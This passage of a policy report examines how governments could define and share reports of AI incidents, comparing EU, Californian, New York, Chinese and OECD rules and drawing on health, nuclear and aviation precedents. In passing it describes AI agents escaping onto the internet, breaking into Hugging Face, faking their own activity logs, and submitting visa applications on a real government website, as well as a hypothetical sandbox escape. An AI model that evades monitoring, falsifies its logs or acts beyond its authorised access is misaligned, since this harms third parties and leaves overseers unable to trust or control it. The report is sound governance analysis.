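One counterargument is that different rules let governments try several approaches and copy what works. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, writing that a single state could serve as a laboratory for new policies. In AI regulation, California learned that the reporting threshold in its law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and other legislatures can now set a lower one. The EU's delay affected only its own rules, whereas dozens of states would have had to renegotiate a worldwide treaty with the same timetable.

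But governments learn from such experiments only if someone measures the results. The UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and found that their effectiveness had rarely been tested. The companies that build the models still produce many of the safety assessments. To compare China's compulsory pre-release tests with America's voluntary ones, researchers would need to know how often each lets a dangerous model through. That is hard to establish because the two countries test for different dangers and the United States does not publish its threshold.

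Brandeis added the condition that a state's experiment be "without risk to the rest of the country". A rule about labelling chatbots largely meets that condition, since a bad rule mostly harms the people who live under it, but a rule that lets a developer test hacking agents with weak isolation does not, because the agents may break into computers abroad. The case for letting national rules vary is therefore good for local harms and poor for cross-border ones. For cross-border harms, a shared minimum standard for containing agents and warning victims would protect people who had no vote on the rules.

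### Which differences can governments work around?

Interoperability can help when two governments want similar information but collect it in different ways. For example, they can keep their own laws but agree on a common form, or accept each other's tests of the same ability. Interoperability cannot help when one government wants to keep the information from the other, or denies that an international body should have any authority over the subject.

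| Difference | What could bridge it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and terms, including "AI" and "super intelligence" | A shared template with a list of equivalent terms | Each country's own legal duties |
| Confidentiality rules | Agreements between regulators to protect what they exchange | Reports that no law requires a company to make |
| Tests of different dangers | Common methods for dangers that both sides recognise | Political content tests |
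| Many agencies in each country | One named contact for each government | Disputes over who can act on a warning |
| Classified tests | Sharing safeguards, or results with trusted allies | Secrecy towards rivals |
| Chip export controls | No technical arrangement | A dispute over power and security |
| American rejection of global governance | Cooperation without a supervising body | No international power to enforce rules |

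Even rivals may be able to cooperate on some tests. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as risks, and the US government already tests for nuclear misuse. Asia Society argues that these dangers may be the easiest place to begin technical exchange, because neither country wants such weapons to spread. Cooperating on tests for hacking is harder, because the two governments hack each other and a detailed test could help the other side attack.

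For developing countries, a shared form would solve only a small part of the problem. A ministry with no one trained to investigate AI incidents cannot properly fill in even a well-designed form. Money, training and access to computing power would help such a ministry more, and donors can provide them without first agreeing on who should govern AI.

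## Can countries agree on what counts as an AI incident?

A shared reporting form is of little use if the people filling it in disagree about what an AI incident is. Suppose Canada counts every harmful event involving AI and records 400 in a year, while Japan counts only deaths and serious injuries and records 12. Nobody could tell from those numbers which country had the bigger problem.

The definition also determines when a company has to report an incident. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, so the deadline never applied. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents they had had and which ones affected the EU. Companies that define "incident" differently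 could answer honestly and still give figures that aren't comparable.

### The OECD's definitions

The OECD has come closest to a common definition, though China is not a member. Experts and government officials worked on the wording for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, and the expert group's co-chairs included officials from the European Commission and the White House.

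Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the result. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
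- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms, though disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible to qualify. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a whole community or society. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses.

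The definition of an incident is broad enough to include deliberate misuse, damage to a company's reputation and harm that occurs before a system reaches the public. Both a fatal robotaxi crash and training a model on a novelist's books in breach of copyright count as incidents. This breadth probably made agreement easier. The definitions create no legal duties, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means.

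### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has also designed a common reporting form, which the member countries of the Global Partnership on AI approved in December 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 items for the form from 88 candidates in four existing databases and frameworks. It arranges them in eight groups, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected, the AI model and the task it was doing.

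Only seven items are mandatory:

1. a title
2. a description of the incident
3. how the AI system relates to it (for example, as a direct cause or a contributing factor)
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity
7. type of harm

The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are optional. This lets a hospital report a suspicious event even if it doesn't know what software was involved. But a report can also be complete without the facts that regulators in two countries would need to discover that the same model had failed in both. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more items mandatory, and these four are the obvious ones to add for cross-border incidents whenever the person reporting knows them.

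### What the laws require

The legal definitions are narrower than the OECD's, because a company that misses a deadline can face a penalty.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | "Serious incident" under Article 3(49): death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
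| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | As for Article 55 | Voluntary; OpenAI signed in 2025 |
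| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident": death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
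| New York's RAISE Act | The same four triggers | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Harm to networks, systems or data, whether or not AI was involved | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | In force since November 2025 |

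Article 73 will probably have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply, because it covers only those systems. The European Commission had expected the article to apply from August 2026 and published draft guidance and a reporting template in advance, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Frontier developers report under Article 55, and the Code of Practice explains how they can comply with it.

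SB 53 has influenced other states, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A company reporting an incident under SB 53 has to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. California may pass a report to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

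New York's deadline is shorter and may also start earlier. It depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a company may have to report while it is still investigating.

China's closest equivalent to these laws covers cybersecurity in general. It requires the organisation that runs the affected network to report an incident, whatever software the attacker used. Separately, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers who find that their service has produced illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. A regulator could therefore learn of a forbidden political answer and a hacked hospital through separate channels, and neither report would necessarily describe a failure of an AI system.

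### Three events, five answers

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same three events. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The second is a hypothetical near miss in which a model under test finds a way out of its isolated environment, but a monitor stops it before it reaches the internet. In the third, also hypothetical, a man kills himself after months of conversations in which a general-purpose chatbot encouraged him to do so.

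| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Near miss in a laboratory | Death linked to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | Serious incident |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within 5 days | Company tracks it but need not report it | Yes, within 10 days |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, according to California officials | Only if the model deceived its developer | Probably not |
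| China's cybersecurity measures | Depends on the scale of the loss | No | No |

The break-in is the hardest case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests it against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four triggers require at least a bodily injury, so they do not apply. The fourth applies only if the model used deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

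When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR reported in late August, after California had made its decision, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case for deception. The catastrophic risk requirement remains a serious obstacle, because the laws require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The state's emergency services office defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cyberattack involving an AI developer.

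The answer is different under European rules. Stolen login credentials are not obviously "serious harm to property", though the theft could count as a breach of fundamental rights law if it exposed the personal data of people in the EU. The Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, so the theft doesn't have to fit either category. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, so on this reading OpenAI had to send the Commission a first report by 25 July. However, the AI Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and a company could argue that the Code cannot add to it.

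In the near miss, no law in the table requires a report if the model only tried to escape. If it also falsified its logs, California's deception trigger might apply, even though nobody outside the laboratory was harmed. California could therefore receive a report about a failed escape while a successful one goes unreported.

In the chatbot case, the main difficulty is showing that the conversations contributed to the death. The OECD and EU definitions both include indirect causes, so a plausible link may be enough. But EU law requires only certain companies to report incidents. A small firm that runs a companion app on someone else's model may have no duty under Article 55, because it did not develop the model, and none under Article 73 unless the app is high-risk. In California, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and harmful conversations do not clearly amount to a loss of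 control over the model. The state regulates companion chatbots through another law, SB 243, which will require annual figures on referrals to crisis services but not a report on each death.

### Harm done or harm possible?

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed some of its reporting triggers to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). One argument for a narrow trigger is that a regulator with a small staff could otherwise receive more reports than it can review. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents may block hundreds of forbidden actions every day, and somebody could call each one a hazard.

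Arnold and Llerena reply that governments and the public will usually hear about a disaster anyway, so a law that covers only disasters produces little new information. A company may also not know whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe until someone investigates, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no one is hurt, and allow slower, periodic reports for less urgent events.

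The events of the summer support their view. OpenAI had seen its agents escape onto the internet well before the attack on Hugging Face, so a duty to report such escapes would have given a regulator several weeks' notice. The regulator might still have failed to understand the danger or act in time.

The Code of Practice offers a compromise. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code does so three times. Companies must use information about near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. This helps the company learn, but another company with the same weakness would not learn about the near miss. Hennis also notes that the Code describes reporting a serious incident as "not an admission of wrongdoing",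 which may make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. OpenAI's report on the German wiki was probably one of these, since it is hard to see what serious harm the agents did to a dormant website.

### Malfunction or misuse?

The OECD counts harm as an AI incident whether the system failed or did what a criminal asked. SB 53 covers misuse mainly when the result is catastrophic, so if a gang used a frontier model to steal $10 million from a bank, the theft would not trigger a report.

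Separating malfunctions from misuse has practical benefits. A malfunction usually calls for a change to the model or its safeguards, and the developer has the best evidence. Misuse also calls for a police investigation, and the victim often notices it first. A combined total would hide both trends. If cases of misuse doubled while malfunctions halved, the total could stay the same.

But leaving misuse out would be worse, because the figures would then omit the autumn rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The two categories also overlap, because a criminal often succeeds by getting round a safeguard that should have worked. The OECD's form sensibly has separate options for a direct cause, a contributing factor, human error and intentional misuse, and the person reporting can choose more than one.

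### Internal or released models?

Product safety law usually applies once a company puts a product on sale. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that the Act's reporting duty did not yet cover that model, while the Commission could answer that the company already sells other models in Europe and that the attack also involved a second model. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it believes it has authority over such incidents, but no court has ruled on the question.

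California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's rules do. It applies to a developer's frontier models whether or not the public can use them, and a company must state in its report whether the incident involved internal use. Its weakness is its high threshold for harm. A rule that combined SB 53's scope with the Code's trigger for cybersecurity breaches would have covered the break-in with little room for dispute.

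Arnold and Llerena expect internal models to become more important, because developers use their strongest systems themselves before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A definition that covers only incidents after release would miss the period when the developer knows least about what a new model can do.

### How should governments grade severity?

The OECD's form has five main levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A user must first decide whether harm has happened, then judge how severe it was or could have been. Countries are likely to differ on severity because the OECD gives no numerical thresholds for it.

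Other systems do use numerical thresholds, but these differ widely. China's measures have four grades, and the fast deadlines begin at the second-lowest. An incident reaches that grade if it exposes the personal data of at least a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan, about $700,000. California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher. Each threshold may suit its purpose, because China wants to respond to ordinary cyberattacks and California wants to learn about catastrophes. But an incident that counts as "major" in China could be too small to report in California.

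Measuring incidents by deaths and financial losses also works badly for near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events handles them better. It runs from 0 to 7, and an event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if almost all the safety barriers failed. An AI scale could similarly rank a system's escape attempt higher if the last monitor stopped it than if the first one did. Governments would first need to agree on a list of barriers, which is harder for AI than for nuclear plants because laboratories use different safeguards and change them often.

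### What can the OECD's monitor count?

The OECD already runs a public count of AI incidents, the AI Incidents Monitor. According to Perset and colleagues, it finds incidents and hazards in reports from high-traffic news outlets. They also planned to let people submit incidents directly and to label the news reports with the items from the common form.

The monitor records incidents quickly. It listed the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had admitted its part. Regulators can also use it to find serious failures covered in the press for which no company has filed a report, and ask why none was filed.

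The monitor cannot measure how often AI causes harm. Journalists did not know about the June intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal until late September, so anyone counting June's incidents in July would have missed it. A near miss inside a laboratory may never reach the press. A chatbot failure in Lagos that only a small local site covers is less likely to appear in the monitor than the same failure in London. The monitor's severity grades also mostly cover physical harm, with categories for hazards, injuries and deaths, so a theft of data is hard to grade.

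Trends are difficult to interpret for another reason. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or editors may have become more interested. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much people used each system, and developers hold most of that information.

### Would a crosswalk be enough?

Governments could keep their own laws and translate reports using a crosswalk, a table that matches each term in one set of rules with its nearest equivalent in another. The EU has taken a step in this direction by seeking to align its Article 73 template with the OECD's form. American law also has precedents, though they don't extend to foreign rules. California can accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own, and New York can approve federal alternatives, according to Davis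 Polk.

Countries would take a long time to agree on a single legal text, since even one government can take years to define a more familiar kind of incident. In 2022, the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later it still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

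A crosswalk works well for events that companies have already reported. A death that OpenAI reports to the Commission would fit easily into the OECD's "serious incident" category. Deception that harmed nobody, if reported in California, would be classified as a hazard or a serious hazard. The crosswalk is reliable as long as the original report contains the basic facts, including the date, country and model.

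But a crosswalk does not help when nobody has to file a report. If California does not require a company to report a break-in, France will not learn that its citizens' data is at risk by matching "critical safety incident" with "serious incident". Countries therefore need to define at least one trigger for warnings in the same way. One candidate is an AI system entering a computer system outside its developer's control without permission. A company could apply that test within hours, without estimating damage or deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone. The test would have covered both the Hugging Face and Australian portal cases.

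Governments could begin with a crosswalk for statistics and this one trigger for warnings, without changing their wider definitions. The OECD could draft both as part of its existing work on incidents, although countries would still have to adopt the trigger themselves. The OECD would also have to update the crosswalk as laws change. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and California's rules may change too. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

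## How would an international incident reporting system work?

No international body yet runs a system through which governments routinely report AI incidents to one another. In a complete system, a company that detects an incident would tell a national contact point, an office its government has chosen for the purpose. That office would grade the incident and warn any country it may affect. Specialists would then analyse the incident in confidence and publish lessons for other developers.

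### Why warning and learning need different systems

The first four steps make up a warning system, which has to work within hours or days. A warning can be short and partly wrong and still be useful, because the recipient mainly needs to know what to look for and where. The last two steps make up a learning system, which can work over months. It needs a full and candid account of the incident, including the bad decisions staff made.

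One body may not suit both emergency warnings and reports meant to help others learn from mistakes. The body that receives emergency warnings may need the power to order a company to stop, so a regulator or security agency is the natural choice. But people are less willing to admit mistakes to an office that can punish them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs.

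OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The AI Office was doing its job as a regulator, but other companies may conclude from the investigation that they should say as little as the law allows.

### From the company to the contact point

If an AI agent run by a Californian company gets into a Portuguese hospital's network, the company can report the intrusion only if it notices it, so governments have to decide how much monitoring to require. Automated alarms are not enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive alarms would catch more incidents, but staff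 would have to check more false alarms.

The company also has to keep records of the agent's actions, its instructions and permissions, and the names of the people who approved the task. Storage costs money, and logs that contain users' data create a privacy risk. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Without such a rule, a company could routinely delete the records before anyone knew they were needed.

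The hospital, a security researcher or a user may notice the problem before the company does, so the system should accept their reports too. Some campaigns leave no sign at the developer. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Having so many channels means that somebody has to match reports of the same event.

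A single contact point is easiest for the person reporting. Wei and Heim describe how the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. Such an office needs staff day and night. It can also delay reports if it has to ask permission before acting. Britain's contact point for disease outbreaks seeks sign-off from the health ministry before notifying the World Health Organization (WHO), even for a disease that countries must always report, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

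The first report should be brief, with details to follow. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian breach before telling the government. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Early reports will contain errors, so companies need to be able to correct them without a penalty. The company should also warn the Portuguese hospital directly, without waiting for either government.

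### Grading the incident and warning other countries

The contact point then decides whether other countries need to know. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with eight criteria and three results: escalate, alert or discard. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, and "alert" means that they should share information or offer help. Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. For anything else, officials consider how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other developers share.

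When Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten incidents, it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which police in other countries might have wanted to know about. The test also groups related incidents, so it caught a wave of sexual deepfakes that would have looked minor individually. The researchers chose the incidents themselves, and ten are too few to show how many false alarms the test would produce in daily use.

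Next, the contact point can warn Portugal directly or go through an international hub. A direct call is faster if the caller knows the right office. A hub can keep an up-to-date list of contacts and reach small countries that the caller might forget, but it is one more place where secrets can leak. Either way, the hospital needs to know when the agent connected, from which internet addresses and what it accessed, but not how the model is designed.

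A warning can also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agent had entered a defence ministry's network, the ministry might have mistaken the accident for an attack by the US government. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, recommends that governments set up a technical channel in advance and use it before publicly blaming anyone abroad.

### Confidential analysis and published lessons

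After the hospital has secured its network, investigators need the full record. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that the investigators should be independent of both the company and its regulator. Otherwise companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them. Independence requires another institution with its own budget and technical experts. Keeping evidence confidential also disadvantages victims who want to use it in a lawsuit. One compromise is to keep what people tell the investigators confidential but let courts demand the company's original logs.

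The published lessons should explain what failed and how to fix it, without giving criminals a working method. Publication may have to wait until other developers have fixed the same weakness. It is hard to hide which company was involved when so few build frontier models. Publishing lessons achieves little if nobody acts on them, so GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing failures and regulators to check that developers follow those plans.

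### The health precedent

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, are the closest precedent for the warning system. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, a country has 48 hours to assess a possible emergency by asking four questions:

- Could the event do serious damage to public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary for that place or time?
- Is it likely to spread to other countries?
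- Are other governments likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Countries must also report any case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS. Gomez and colleagues modelled their three automatic triggers on this list of diseases.

The two-out-of-four rule would suit AI because officials could apply it before they knew how much harm had occurred. It is unusual for an agent to break into a system without being told to, and the same agent may have entered systems in other countries. The Portuguese case would therefore qualify even if the agent had read no patient records.

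These rules worked poorly at the start of COVID-19. The WHO learned about the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. A laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January but did not publish the genome until 11 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and many governments then did little for weeks.

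Part of the problem is when the clock starts. In proposed amendments compiled by the WHO (2023), the United States, India, Russia and other countries wanted to write the 48-hour limit into the article on notification. Their versions would have started the clock when the national contact point received the information, so a country would not have breached the limit if a local official had kept quiet for two weeks. An AI rule that started the clock only when a company's report reached the government would have the same weakness.

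Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments restricted travel from southern Africa. If a country reported a dangerous flaw in its leading AI model, foreign customers could likewise drop the product. Governments could make countries less afraid to report by agreeing in advance not to ban a product solely because its home country reported a problem, as long as the developer was fixing it.

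Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) calls the global response to COVID-19 disjointed. Its case studies suggest that governments handle a crisis better when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. That is a good reason to name contact points and hold drills before a serious AI incident.

### The nuclear precedent

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear power station gave the outside world its first clear sign of the Chernobyl accident two days earlier. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. By the end of September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

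The convention applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must notify the countries that may be physically affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The country must give the accident's time, place and nature, then further facts such as the likely cause and the weather. Countries may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

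The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. In 2011 Japan told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the tsunami. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were responsible, and no country admitted to a release despite the convention. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had happened because they could measure it themselves.

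### The aviation precedent

Civil aviation has the strongest system for learning from accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Each of them can appoint a representative to take part. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. They investigate only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. They must also investigate serious near misses.

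A similar rule for AI would let Portugal take part in the investigation alongside the United States. In 2026 Australia had to rely on what OpenAI told it.

Even when an accident is investigated well, someone still has to act quickly to prevent another. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing and the US regulator sent pilots a warning within ten days, and Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within about a month. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The final report on the Indonesian crash came out seven months after the second crash. The no-blame rule is also harder to uphold when the investigating country is at fault. After Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, Iran denied it for three days and then led the official investigation.

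In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can confidentially report smaller mistakes and near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator funds the system and generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting and say that people trust it partly because NASA does not regulate airlines.

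Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 paper, notes that AI incident databases have no investigators like aviation's. Shared records, better aircraft and better training have all made flying safer. The paper repeats the common view that shared records explain much of the improvement, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

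### What makes AI harder

In all three precedents, a government can collect some evidence without the help of the organisation at fault. Doctors in another country can test a patient, a monitoring station can detect radiation, and investigators can recover wreckage and flight recorders. An AI incident leaves no such physical trace. The Portuguese hospital may have records of the break-in, but only the company knows what instructions its agent received and how the agent reasoned. A private firm therefore holds the best evidence, and its own government may never have seen it.

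The company's records may also contain commercial secrets, such as how it trains its models or what its customers are doing. Governments have military secrets too, so a defence ministry would be unlikely to report that its AI agent had damaged a foreign network. The nuclear convention leaves reports about weapons optional, and a civilian AI reporting system will probably have to exclude military AI to win wide support. Countries would then need another channel for military accidents, which are the most likely to look like attacks.

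Flight recorders offer a partial solution. Aviation regulators decided in advance what an aircraft must record and how well the recorder must withstand a crash. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to keep tamper-resistant logs of what their agents do outside the company, perhaps with a copy that the agents cannot reach. But a log contains only what its designers chose to record, and the requirement would not help when a criminal runs an open model at home.

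### When would a government report? An illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows what sustains honest reporting. Each of two countries has one incident per round and can report or conceal it. Reporting harms the reporting country by c = 2, for example through embarrassment and lost sales. It also benefits that country by a = 0.5, for example through technical help, and benefits the other country by b = 5.

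In a single round, a country reports an incident only if a exceeds c. Here, reporting would leave the country 1.5 worse off, so it conceals the incident, even though the other country would gain 5 from the report.

Repeated rounds can change that. Call the net cost of reporting g, so g = c − a = 1.5. While both countries report, each gains b − g = 3.5 per round. A country that conceals an incident saves 1.5 now, but with probability p the other country finds out and cooperation ends for good. Let w be the weight a country puts on the next round compared with this one, from 0 to just under 1. Concealment then has an expected future cost of wp(b − g)/(1 − w). Reporting lasts if this is at least g, which means:

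w ≥ g / (g + p(b − g))

| Case | Smallest w at which reporting lasts |
|---|---|
| The other country always discovers concealment | 0.30 |
| It discovers concealment one time in five | 0.68 |
| One time in five, but reporting costs 1 instead of 2 | 0.36 |
| One time in five, but the other country's reports are worth only 2 | 0.94 |

Detection matters a great deal, but so does how much a country loses by reporting. Halving that loss has the same effect here as raising the chance of discovery from 20% to about 77%. Confidentiality is one way to reduce the loss, because it keeps the report from newspapers and competitors. But if it also hides that an incident happened at all, concealment becomes harder to discover. The organisation running the system should therefore protect names and technical secrets, and look for unreported incidents in what victims, researchers and journalists have found.

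The last row resembles the position of the United States. Because it hosts most of the leading developers, it would probably send more warnings than it received and so have less to lose if cooperation ended. Other countries might have to offer it something else, such as help in tracing criminals who use American AI systems. The model also assumes that a government knows about the incident, but in practice the company usually knows first and has its own reasons for and against reporting it.

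### What have governments and researchers proposed?

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal from a government leader. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, he proposed an international pilot for reporting serious failures and near misses, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participating countries would first agree on categories and on what to record, then test secure ways to exchange reports before considering anything wider. Governments and businesses that use AI could also report problems, so the system would not depend entirely on developers.

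EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot in which exchanges would respect commercial and security secrets. Norway and Finland, which hosted the meeting, promised further expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. A small version still looks achievable, because Wong and other leaders had endorsed a September declaration urging governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

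Company leaders proposed ideas for incident reporting at the Security Council in September. Dario Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, Xinhua reported. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. Traces would be excellent for learning from incidents, but they can contain stolen passwords and working attack methods, so giving them to investigators would be safer than publishing them. Sam Altman called for fast reporting but did not say which body should receive the reports or set a deadline (林, 2026, *AI事故誰通報*).

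The United States is designing an incident reporting process that could become its contact point for an international system. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's AI task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A military official can handle classified evidence, but foreign governments and companies may hesitate to send candid reports to a department that develops weapons.

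Researchers have proposed requiring reports before harm occurs. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, explaining why the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This would cover many near misses. But a company that wrote vague claims would rarely have to report anything, so the agency would need to check the case in advance.

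GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious near misses, and wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly.

### Objections and replies

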